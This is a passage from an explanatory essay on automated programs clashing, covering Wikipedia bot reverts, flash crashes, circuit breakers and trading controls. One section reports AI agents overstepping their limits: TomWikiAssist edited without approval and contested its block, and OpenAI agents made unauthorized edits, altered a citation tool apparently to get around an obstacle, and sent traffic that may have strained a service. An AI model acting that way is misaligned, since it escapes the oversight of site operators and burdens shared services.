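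This seems to contradict the finding that bots revert each other in a balanced way. The discrepancy is probably because Tsvetkova and colleagues totaled the reverts between each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately. Two bots doing the same job will sometimes revert each other on different pages. Over several years, their totals can look balanced even though they never revert each other twice on the same page.

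Press coverage of the first study had presented Xqbot and DarknessBot as rivals, so Geiger and Halfaker traced one of the bots' encounters. It involved redirects, which are pages that send readers from one title to another, such as from "Obama" to "Barack Obama". When an editor renames an article, its old title becomes a redirect, and any redirect that pointed to the old title now sends readers through two steps. Bots fix these double redirects by pointing the first page straight to the article.

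The page in this case was a redirect to the article on relations between Japan and the United States, whose title changed three times:

| Date | What editors did to the article's title | Where the redirect then pointed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen with a longer dash | To the title with the dash |
| February 2009 | Put spaces around the dash | To the spaced title, after Xqbot updated it within five hours |
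| September 2009 | Took the spaces out again | To the unspaced title, after DarknessBot updated it |

DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text the redirect had before Xqbot's edit, so a method that compares hashes counts it as a revert. Another 24 such reverts took place within minutes, on other redirects to the same article. But the two bots were running identical code and doing the same job. Any disagreement was among the people who kept renaming the article, and even they may just have been following a style guide that had changed.

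Links between language editions produced reverts in the same way. If editors renamed an article and later changed the name back, bots on every other edition had to update their links twice, and the second update restored the old text.

To find out how many reverts were of this kind, Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by the short notes that bots leave to describe their edits. They used over 60 search patterns and checked random samples against the edits themselves. On the English edition, links between languages accounted for 49% of the reverts in articles and double redirects for 45%. Across all seven editions, the two tasks together made up 95.8%.

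### How much was real conflict

Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts were genuine conflicts, in which two bots' rules required opposing edits to an article. This upper limit counts every revert they had identified as a bot fight, every one they could not classify and every one whose note used the word "revert". Their preferred estimate is about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts in 15 years. It keeps only those in which the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its revert.

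The lower figure depends on some debatable choices. A slow dispute could fall outside the 180-day limit. The notes describe what a developer intended the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. Geiger and Halfaker traced the redirect case edit by edit, but they explained the language links largely by analogy with it. They work mainly in English, but these links made up more than nine-tenths of the bot reverts on the German, French and Japanese editions. Clashing naming rules might have caused some of these reverts, as Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected.

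Geiger and Halfaker left out about 16,500 language-link reverts as routine, although these met the same test of repetition and speed. Counting all of them as genuine disputes would raise the share of real conflict only to about 3.5%. Their main conclusion, that nearly all the reverts were ordinary maintenance, therefore doesn't depend on how they classified this group.

Tsvetkova and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the reverts were a small proportion of bots' edits and that the conflicts had probably ended by the time they wrote it. For *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* (2021), two students, Newcomb and Mangane, read the edits of four bots in context. They found some malfunctions but no conflict between bots, although four bots is a very small sample.

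### Why the count misled

Researchers had good reason to treat reverts as a sign of conflict among people. An earlier study by Kittur and colleagues found that the number of reverts strongly predicted which pages Wikipedians themselves judged to be in dispute. A person who undoes someone's work usually objects to it, but a bot may undo another bot's edit only because the facts have changed since it was made.

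The cases that Geiger and Halfaker examined show how little the number of reverts has to do with conflict:

| Bots | Date | Reverts | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addbot and various link bots | March 2013 | 146,614 | Addbot deleted links that had become redundant |
| Bots on a page for reporting vandals | up to 2016 | 54,946 | Some bots posted reports, and others cleared them once an administrator had decided |
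| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | July 2016 | 396 | A bug in one bot damaged references that the other repaired |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 2010–2012 | 41 | The bots had opposing rules about links |
| Xqbot and DarknessBot | September 2009 | 25 | Both bots kept redirects up to date |

The two largest counts of undone edits come from bots whose owners had no quarrel, and the counts don't measure harm. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again, 41 times in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. In its notes, CyberBot II still described its edits as "Rescuing 1 sources". Readers of 15 articles were therefore likely to find broken references. Mathbot and FrescoBot, by contrast, undid each other's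 changes to something no reader could see.

Counting reverts between bots also misses some problems. One malfunctioning bot added huge numbers of unnecessary tags before an administrator blocked it, and the clean-up would look the same in the data as routine maintenance. Other researchers have raised concerns about anti-vandalism bots that undo newcomers' first contributions, which the count leaves out because the reverted editors are people.

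Wikipedia can still serve as a precedent for programs that interfere with each other without anyone intending it. But the evidence is a few thousand reverts, perhaps as many as 20,000, over 15 years, and most of the cases Geiger and Halfaker describe did little harm.

### Approval, blocking and Wikidata

Wikipedia had controls on its bots. The English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. Its members include people who write bots and people who don't. A bot's owner must describe a specific task and answer any objections, and the bot may not edit articles until the group agrees. The bot normally has its own account and must say in its notes what it is doing.

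Owners remain responsible for their bots after approval. Anyone can complain to the owner, and the group can withdraw its approval if the owner doesn't respond. Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. About 1,250 administrators could do this on the English edition in 2017, while Knight's staff in 2012 had no clear guidance on when to shut off a faulty program. Dozens of other editions have similar rules, and the smallest rely on a stricter process that covers many editions at once.

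The group approves one task at a time, so it can miss conflicts between tasks. Adding links to a list and tidying links are both sensible tasks, and a reviewer would have to know the exact form of the links to see that they clash. Owners therefore have to settle many problems among themselves after the bots are running. In August 2009, editors renamed a category of video games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove an old instruction that RussBot followed. RussBot moved them all back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, deleted the old instruction and suggested that Cydebot's developer make a change to prevent it happening again.

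Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. After several people complained about CyberBot II, its developer quickly switched it off and repaired it. But settling a dispute over Mathbot took two months and 17,500 words of discussion, because the developers disagreed about which pages its lists should link to.

The biggest source of reverts disappeared for a different reason. Each article used to store its own links to the same article in other languages. An article in 13 languages needed 12 links on each of its 13 pages, 156 in total, and renaming it in one language meant correcting the other 12 pages. Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these links with a single list of 13 titles, so a rename now means correcting only one entry.

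Bots then had to delete the old links from millions of pages. On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German branch, applied for permission for his bot, Addbot, to do this on the English edition. The group approved it within two days, and he sought agreement from other editions. For each article, Addbot checked which links Wikidata already held and removed only those. It finished most of its work on the English edition in 20 days in March, making the 146,614 reverts in the table.

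As a result, reverts between bots peaked in 2013, the year Wikipedia was removing their main cause. Anyone using reverts to measure conflict would have concluded that the bots were out of control. On the Chinese edition, reverts between bots fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. On the English edition, they fell only to about their 2010 level, probably in part because editors still rename articles and bots still have to fix the redirects.

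### AI agents that nobody approved

The approval rules are designed for bots with a known owner and a fixed task. In March 2026 an AI agent with the username TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles on the English edition without approval or a fixed list of pages. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Gizmodo reports, citing the agent's blog, that Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia but it chose the articles itself, and that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it.

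Editors blocked the bot. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it responded, unlike earlier bots, by filing a conduct complaint against them and publishing blog posts about its treatment. In one post, it wrote that the block was fair because it had never applied for approval.

Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that the English edition has also tightened its guideline on text from large language models. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about agents that can work around the clock.

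In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found activity by OpenAI agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that nearly all their edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which ordinary readers don't see, and that nobody had sought approval for them. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes the agents were trying to use it to fetch data from other websites. If so, they were looking for a way around an obstacle, which none of the older bots could do.

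The agents also sent millions of requests for data, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate with each other or had compromised its data.

Approval and blocking were designed for programs that edit pages, and they offer little protection against programs that overload a service by reading from it. The foundation's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy to identify, so that website owners can decide how the agents use their services.

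## How fast the programs acted and how fast people noticed

Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, whereas Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for two and a half years and did almost no harm. The table compares how fast the programs acted in each episode with how long people took to notice and stop them.

| Episode | Time per step | Total duration | Time until a person noticed | Time from then until it stopped | Who or what noticed |
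|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Fractions of a second per trade; a minute for the large seller's volume target | About 28 minutes, including four and a half for the E-mini's steepest fall | Probably a few minutes | The E-mini's fall ended with an automatic pause; most shares recovered about 15 minutes later | Trading firms' software, the futures exchange's safeguard and traders watching prices |
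| Knight Capital | Under a thousandth of a second per trade, on average | 45 minutes | About 5 minutes | About 40 minutes | Stock exchange officials and Knight's staff |
| Amazon | A day per round | About 7 weeks | About 6 weeks | 11 days | A biologist whose lab wanted the book |
| Wikipedia (Mathbot and FrescoBot) | About 6 weeks per round | Two and a half years | About two and a half years | Not known | Someone who raised it on a discussion page |

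The Amazon times depend on the estimate that the price began climbing in late February. Nobody recorded when a person first noticed the Flash Crash.

Programs can do damage before anyone has time to act, and they can do damage that lasts because nobody notices it. In the Flash Crash, even a trader who saw the E-mini start its steepest fall had less than five minutes to check for news, work out the cause and agree on a response. The Wikipedia bots Mathbot and FrescoBot left about six weeks between rounds of their clash, and a developer could have fixed it at any point, but readers saw no change on the page and had no reason to complain.

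CyberBot II and AnomieBOT clashed much more often, about every two hours and twenty minutes on one article. People probably noticed this clash sooner because it broke references that readers could see, not because it happened more often.

The same feedback loop can pose either danger, depending on how long each round takes. The fly book's price took about 51 rounds to climb from $135 to $23.7 million, or about seven weeks at one round a day. At one round every 20 minutes, the fastest Amazon allowed, the climb would have taken 17 hours and might have finished before a seller who left work early returned the next day.

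Knight's loss involved both dangers, because nobody acted on the early e-mails and the program then traded too fast for staff to keep up. But people noticed the trouble within about five minutes. If its unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, Knight had by then built up at most about $740 million of the eventual $6.65 billion. At Knight's overall rate of loss, stopping then would have cost about $50 million. Most of the damage came in the next 40 minutes, while staff looked for the cause.

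### Price jumps too fast for people

Some price movements are over before a person could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues worked with the market data company Nanex to search for such movements in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They published a version of the study in a journal in 2013.

The study counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. It found 18,520 of these events, more than ten per trading day. One crash and one spike shown in the study each lasted 25 milliseconds.

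The researchers claimed that events too fast for people to react to followed a different statistical pattern from slower ones. Large price movements often follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a movement always makes it rarer by the same factor. For example, if 2% falls were a quarter as common as 1% falls, 4% falls would be a quarter as common as 2% falls. Events that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law well. The fit broke down as the researchers included shorter events, and they put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

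They compared these times with how fast people think. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in checkmate, and an ordinary person needs about a second to notice something and react. They concluded that people still influence prices over periods longer than a second, but only machines do over shorter ones. They suggested that the threshold is lower for crashes because most investors own shares, so a sudden fall alarms them more than a rise.

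Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so it can use only a little information about past prices. In their model, traders who look at the last *m* price movements have 2^(*m*+1) strategies to choose from. If there are more traders than strategies, many traders will buy or sell at the same moment without any agreement.

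Suppose 1,600 traders each look at the last three movements, which gives them 16 strategies. If they all bought and sold independently, most of their orders would cancel out, and the typical surplus of buying or selling would be about √1,600, or 40 orders. With crowding, the model's lower limit for the size of the fluctuations is approximately

*N* / √(3 × 2^(*m*+1)),

where *N* is the number of traders. This comes to about 230 orders here, nearly six times as many, and the upper limit is about 326. Crowding also gets worse as the market grows. Doubling the number of traders doubles the crowded fluctuations, but raises the independent ones by only about 41%.

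The model shows how high-speed programs could together move prices sharply, but it is weaker evidence that they did. The price data don't identify the traders, and the match with a chess player's reaction time could be a coincidence. Johnson and colleagues said choosing between explanations might require more detailed data on the trades.

### One large order instead of many programs

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a different explanation based on US share-trading rules. They studied 5,140 mini flash crashes from four especially turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010.

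The same share trades on many US exchanges at once. A rule protects buyers' best bid at each exchange, so a seller normally can't accept a lower price at one exchange when another exchange's best bid is higher. The rule doesn't protect the bids below the best one. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader sell to the best bids on all exchanges at the same time and then sell the rest at a single exchange, however low the price there.

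Suppose exchange A has offers to buy 100 shares at $50, 100 at $49.50 and 100 at $49. Exchange B has offers to buy 100 at $50 and another 1,000 at $49.99. A trader who wants to sell 400 shares can send 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and 300 to A. The last 100 sell for $49, a fall of 2%, even though buyers at B would have paid $49.99.

Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the events to sweep orders. In another 5%, an exchange automatically sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere to comply with the rule, then filled the rest from its own order book. They could not classify the remaining 27%. On 7 October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to their earlier level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and all but the first were marked as sweep orders.

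Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule about falling prices could not explain the events, because spikes were about as common as crashes. This objection doesn't apply to Golub and colleagues' explanation, because sweep orders can buy as well as sell.

This explanation doesn't rule out high-frequency traders as the cause. Golub and colleagues suspected them because the events were so fast and because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders, though they called this speculation. But if most of the events each came from a single trader's order, they didn't require a cascade of interacting programs.

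Later studies also found that large orders mattered. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) used the same definition and found 5,529 events in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. A person can place such an order as easily as a program can. But the data gave times only to the nearest second, so the researchers had to estimate the spacing of trades within each second.

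They also compared the order books of Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, and Apple, which had nine. Goldman's order book had many gaps, or prices at which nobody was offering to trade, while Apple's had few. A large order for Goldman shares therefore had to jump across the gaps. This may help explain why Johnson and colleagues, who had suggested a hidden link between these tiny crashes and the financial crisis of 2008, found the most events in the shares of financial companies. Thin order books and larger orders during the crisis are a simpler explanation.

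Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the exercise for 2014 and 2021, using more precise timestamps and 100 heavily traded shares in each year. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Part of the increase came from 28 January 2021, when American Airlines alone had 444 events as investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Events were most common just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and just after it closed at 4 p.m., when offers in the order book tend to be scarce.

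Henrichs and colleagues concluded that gaps in the order book, rather than programs reacting to each other, explained most of the events. But many of those gaps open because traders cancel their offers. If programs cancel in response to other programs, their interaction could still contribute before the large order arrives. Henrichs and colleagues could not test this because they didn't have the full order book, and they did not rule out other causes.

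The events also rarely happened together. In Braun and colleagues' data, 91% of the seconds with any event had only one. The busiest second, at 10:35:01 a.m. on 10 December 2008, had eight crashes, all in the shares of energy companies. The events show that prices can move faster than people can react, but few look like the start of a disruption that spreads through the market.

### Treasuries, sterling and crypto

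Larger markets have also had sudden price swings since 2010. One occurred on 15 October 2014 in US Treasuries, the bonds with which the government borrows. *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and other officials of the five US agencies that investigated, says that prices had already risen that morning after disappointing retail sales figures. An hour later, prices moved sharply and came back within 12 minutes, although there was apparently no new information.

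The yield on ten-year Treasuries moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day, equivalent to roughly 3% of the bond's price, and closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes the agencies' finding that their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement". The agencies therefore did not blame automated trading alone, even though the speed of the movement made it an obvious possible cause.

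On 7 October 2016 the British pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then quickly regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, investigated. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, which retells the BIS findings, times one stage of the episode at about eight seconds and gives the pound's lowest price as either $1.06 or $1.12, depending on the data provider. Unlike the E-mini, the pound doesn't trade on a single exchange whose records could settle which price is right.

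BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributes the pound's fall to a combination of the quiet time of day, many traders' need to sell pounds to hedge options, and stop-loss orders that added to the selling. In a speech that month, *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), an executive director of the Bank of England, remarked that the event was over in less time than he would need to buy his morning latte. He said that human and automated traders had both withdrawn when prices became unexpectedly volatile, so both contributed to the shortage of buyers.

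Automated programs had a more direct role in the crypto crash of 10 and 11 October 2025. According to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, the crash followed Donald Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that Friday, to about $104,800. ATOM, a smaller token, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance.

Many crypto traders borrow to make larger bets. Suppose someone puts up $100 and borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of Bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $100, so the exchange's software sells the Bitcoin before the price gets that far. This sale lowers the price a little further, which may push another trader's account below its limit. Anyone who bought at Friday's high, with a position more than about seven times their own money, would have lost all of that money by the low point.

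FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says that exchanges can close accounts before their owners can react, and attributes a spiral of forced sales to heavy borrowing and automatic closures. The feedback loop came from the exchanges working as designed. Their software protected them from traders who could not repay, as automatic pauses had protected trading firms in 2010, and like those pauses it made the fall worse.

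The size of the crash is uncertain. Amberdata, a data company, counted $6.93 billion of forced closures in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC and $9.89 billion over 14 hours. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, written by a law firm, puts the total at about $19.3 billion, across at least 1.6 million accounts. It says the main cause was still disputed and lists a deliberate attack as one possibility. These accounts come from businesses in or around the industry, so they carry less weight than the official investigations of 2014 and 2016.

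Some steep falls are too slow to be flash events. In November 2026 the S&P 500 lost well over 5% in five trading days, about as much as the E-mini lost in four and a half minutes in 2010, but over more than 400 times as much trading time. During the 2026 fall, individual investors had time to change their minds. According to *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026), customers of the brokerage Robinhood bought heavily on the Thursday, then on the Friday sold more individual shares than on any other day that year.

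### Why prices came back

Prices can recover quickly when they fall because of a shortage of buyers rather than bad news. The companies or the currency are still worth about what they were a few minutes earlier, so anyone who buys at the low price can expect a profit, and more people want to buy as the price falls further.

To see how this limits a fall, suppose that each 1% drop in price brings in new buyers who will take 500 contracts a minute. If someone sells 2,000 contracts a minute, the price has to fall 4% before buying matches selling. If the seller takes 15 times as long to sell the same amount, as the large investor in the Flash Crash had done on an earlier occasion, the price has to fall only about 0.3%. When the selling stops, the bargain buyers are still there, and they bid the price back up.

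Buyers also need time to notice the low price and check that it is real. If that takes five minutes, the price can keep falling for five minutes, however low it gets. So faster selling makes a fall deeper, even when the market will eventually correct itself.

The selling also tends to run out, because a stop-loss order sells only once and an exchange can close each trader's account only once. After the investors closest to their limits have sold, the price has to fall further to force out the next group, and the first group's selling may not be enough to push it that far.

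People can easily overestimate how reliable these forces are, because a sudden fall is usually called a flash crash only if the price comes back. The definition that Nanex and later researchers used doesn't require a recovery, so it allows a fairer test. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of prices had reversed at least 80% of the change after a single trade. But about 30% had reversed less than a fifth of it even after 100 trades, and fewer than 40% recovered completely in that time.

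Some of those lasting changes may reflect real information. Henrichs and colleagues found that in 2021 prices were less likely to fall back after a spike than to recover after a crash. They thought general optimism about shares that year might explain this. The crypto crash also began with real news, so a complete recovery within minutes was less likely than in the Treasury market in 2014.

Trading conditions can also stay poor after an event. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices on the affected exchange grew from 0.46% to 1.32% and was still wide a minute later.

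Bargain hunters stop a price from falling only if their buying raises it. On an exchange, each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, which raises the price. But in Amazon's penny sale of 2014, a shop's price stayed at a penny no matter how many people bought.

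## What stopped the damage, and the controls added since

On 6 May 2010 the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when its price was near its lowest, which gave bargain hunters time to see the low price and decide to buy.

### Five seconds

The pause came from a safeguard that CME Group calls Stop Logic. Stop-loss orders can trigger one another when buyers are scarce, so Stop Logic checks how far a chain of them would move the price. The E-mini's limit was 6 index points, about 0.6% at that afternoon's prices. When a chain would exceed the limit, the exchange stops matching orders, but traders can still enter, change or cancel them. It then reopens with an auction, in which every trade takes place at the single price that allows the most contracts to trade.

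Suppose sellers want to sell 300 contracts at any price, and buyers have offered to buy 100 at 1,056 points, 150 at 1,055 and 200 at 1,054. Without a pause, the sale uses up the first two offers and moves the price to 1,054. If buyers for another 200 contracts at 1,056 arrive during a pause, all 300 sell at 1,056 and the price doesn't fall.

That day, Stop Logic paused trading only after the E-mini had lost about 18 points, three times the limit, in roughly 15 seconds. It did not trigger sooner because it measured how far one chain of stop-loss orders would move the price, not how far the price had fallen over a period. CME has since added Velocity Logic, which pauses trading when the price moves too far within a set time.

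It is hard to be sure that the pause ended the fall. CFTC and SEC staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five seconds, but the price had already fallen more than 5% in a few minutes, and some buyers might have come anyway. Five seconds gives a person very little time to decide on a large purchase, though it is plenty for a program and enough for someone who had already decided to buy and was waiting for the price to stop moving.

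When an exchange pauses trading, buyers and sellers stop together, but when trading firms paused their own trading in shares that afternoon, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people kept selling.

In the other episodes, a person had to step in. Somebody reset profnath's price, and Wikipedia developers changed their bots. Knight's erroneous orders stopped when someone cut off the program sending them, though accounts differ on whether Knight or the exchange acted first.

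### Price bands on single shares

Since 2010, regulators and exchanges have added several automatic controls to US share trading and tightened older ones. The table lists their main current settings.

| Control | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | A share gets stuck for 15 seconds at a limit 5% (large companies) or 10% (most others) from its average price over the last five minutes | Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, then pause the share for five minutes |
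| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | An order breaks a limit that the broker has set | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Kill switch | A person's decision, or a limit set in advance | The firm or exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones |
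| Trade cancellation | A trade's price is too far from a reference price | The exchange annuls the trade afterwards |

The first new control, introduced in June 2010, paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule was flawed because a single bad trade could set it off. The first pause, in Washington Post Company shares, followed mistaken trades at about twice the proper price.

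Price bands replaced these pauses from April 2013. Exchanges refuse any trade outside the band, so a mistaken order can't produce an absurd price. In the earlier example, three stop-loss orders sent a $40 share down to a penny. With an average price of $40, the band for a large company runs from $38 to $42. The first investor's order would still sell at $39 and $38, triggering the second investor's order. But the next offer to buy is at $37, so the exchanges would refuse that sale and the second order would have to wait. The third investor's order would never be triggered. If nobody offered to buy at $38 or more within 15 seconds, trading would pause.

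Regulators also banned stub quotes, effective December 2010. Market makers must now keep their buying and selling prices within a set distance of the best market price.

The bands follow the share's own recent price. If that price was wrong, they will be in the wrong place and will slow its correction.

### 24 August 2015

Investors were already worried about China's economy that Monday, and S&P 500 futures had fallen to their overnight limit of 5% before the stock exchanges opened. The futures price therefore no longer indicated how much lower traders thought the market should go. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses under the price-band rules, in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, and most came soon after the opening.

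Some of the funds fell much further than the shares they held. The Vanguard Consumer Staples fund lost about 32% within minutes, while its holdings lost about 9%. The iShares fund that follows the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, although the index was down only about 5%.

As in 2010, market makers could not reliably value the funds or protect themselves by trading the shares inside them, this time because trading in many of those shares had not started yet or was paused. They offered much lower prices or stayed out of the market, and the funds' prices fell.

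The bands then hindered the recovery. The day's first band is centred on the opening price, so a fund that opened far too low had a band that was far too low. When buyers returned, the price rose to the top of the band, and the exchanges paused trading in the fund again. The bands also could not reflect the prices of the shares the fund held, which would have shown that the rise was a correction.

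Even so, this was an improvement on 2010, when some shares sold for a penny. An investor who sold the iShares fund at its lowest price lost about a quarter of its value. The exchanges later changed the rules so that no exchange can resume trading in a paused share until its listing exchange has reopened it. This prevents a few stray orders elsewhere from setting the first price.

### Halting the whole market

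The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they did not stop the Flash Crash. The lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, which the index did not quite reach. A 10% fall would not have triggered a halt anyway, because the rule did not apply at that threshold after 2:30 p.m., and the steep part of the crash began at about 2:41. At its lowest point, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below its previous close, so today's 7% threshold would have halted the market.

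It is debatable whether the Flash Crash should have triggered a 15-minute trading halt. Prices recovered within about 20 minutes. A halt would have given trading firms time to check their data and restart their systems, but it would also have blocked the buyers who ended the fall. Halts are more useful when potential buyers need time, as they probably did that day, than when prices are falling because of real news.

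China tried a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies' shares, moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the day.

On 4 January, the breaker's first trading day, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the pause, it reached 7% in six or seven minutes. On 7 January it fell 5% in about 13 minutes and reached 7% after about two more minutes of trading, so the market closed for the day after about 15 minutes of trading. That evening China's securities regulator suspended the breaker.

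A nearby trading halt gives people a reason to sell early. Suppose a shareholder needs cash this afternoon and the index is down 6%. If the market is certain to stay open, she can wait to see if prices improve. But if a fall of one more percentage point will close it until tomorrow, waiting might leave her with no cash, so selling now is safer. Her sale brings the limit closer, which gives the next shareholder a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this feedback loop the magnet effect, and it gets stronger as the price nears the limit.

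In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. Borrowers can't trade during a halt and could be ruined if prices are much lower afterwards, so they cut their holdings beforehand. Their selling makes prices more volatile near the level that triggers a halt, and more likely to fall that far than they would be without a circuit breaker.

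The Chinese evidence fits this theory, but it covers only two days, and the falls on both had other explanations. Investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end on 8 January, and on 7 January the central bank set a lower value for China's currency. The index rose about 2% the day after the breaker was removed, then fell about 5% the following Monday without one. Falls can also speed up when no trading halt is close, as the E-mini's did in 2010.

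By comparison, US trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index never fell 13%, which would have triggered a second halt, though it closed down 12% on 16 March. An industry group that reviewed these halts in 2021 found that they had worked as intended, with little sign of a magnet effect. The group included the exchanges, which had designed the rules, so it wasn't neutral. The wider gap between the US thresholds probably matters. After the first halt, the US market must fall another six percentage points to reach the second, while China's had to fall only two.

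### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Trading halts respond to price moves, after orders have reached an exchange. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, is meant to stop bad orders before they get there. Some brokers had let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name, with no check in between. The rule requires brokers to place automatic checks on that path and to keep control of them. These checks must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a limit on its total exposure. They must also reject duplicate orders and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake.

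The broker chooses the limits, and the rule can't prevent a broker from putting a check in the wrong place. Knight, for example, checked customers' orders before its faulty program multiplied them, but not afterwards.

British rules require similar checks, and a mistake at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 showed how they can work only partly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulate British financial firms, described the mistake when they fined Citigroup's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million in 2024. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value, and each unit was worth thousands of dollars.

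| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What he entered | $444 billion |
| What automatic blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| What reached the selling program | $196 billion |
| What the program sold before he cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Some checks in Citigroup's system refused part of the order, and no one could override them. Others only displayed warnings, 711 of them in a single pop-up window that showed the first 18 lines. The system let the trader dismiss the window without scrolling through the rest, which he did. No check refused a basket because its total value was impossibly large, though $444 billion was more than 7,000 times what he intended.

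The program was set to sell the basket gradually over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the program had sold 24 times as much as he had intended, and an index of Sweden's largest shares had fallen by as much as 8% before recovering most of the loss. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades stand. Undoing the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

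### Kill switches and cancelled trades

Knight's loss was a strong argument for kill switches. Since January 2018, European Union rules, which also applied in Britain, have required firms that trade with algorithms to be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately. Exchanges must be able to do the same with a firm's orders.

A kill switch that a person must trigger can work only as fast as that person decides to use it. The Citigroup trader could cancel his order at any time, so he in effect had a kill switch, but he took about 15 minutes to use it. A kill switch also does not undo trades already made. If Knight had cut off its program after five minutes, it would still have had to sell the unwanted positions it had built up.

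A market maker's kill switch can also harm others, because it cancels waiting orders that they rely on and so reduces liquidity. If many firms set their switches to trip at similar losses, a sharp fall could trip them all at once, much as firms' automatic pauses coincided in 2010.

Exchanges can cancel bad trades that get through. In 2010 they chose the 60% cutoff only after the crash, so people who bought during it could not know which purchases would stand. Rules the SEC approved that September set the cutoffs in advance. For example, if an error affects 20 or more stocks, the exchange may cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price. The New York Stock Exchange used that cutoff after Knight's error. Since 2022, US exchanges have generally let any trade inside the price bands stand. A buyer can therefore take a bargain within the bands without worrying that the exchange will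 later cancel the purchase but leave the buyer's other trades in place.

Cancelling a mistaken trade is much fairer to the person who made the mistake than to the one who traded with them in good faith. It also has to happen quickly, because someone who buys shares at a mistaken price may sell them minutes later, and the new owner may use them to settle another trade. Each hour adds more people whose trades depend on the first one.

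### What the working controls had in common

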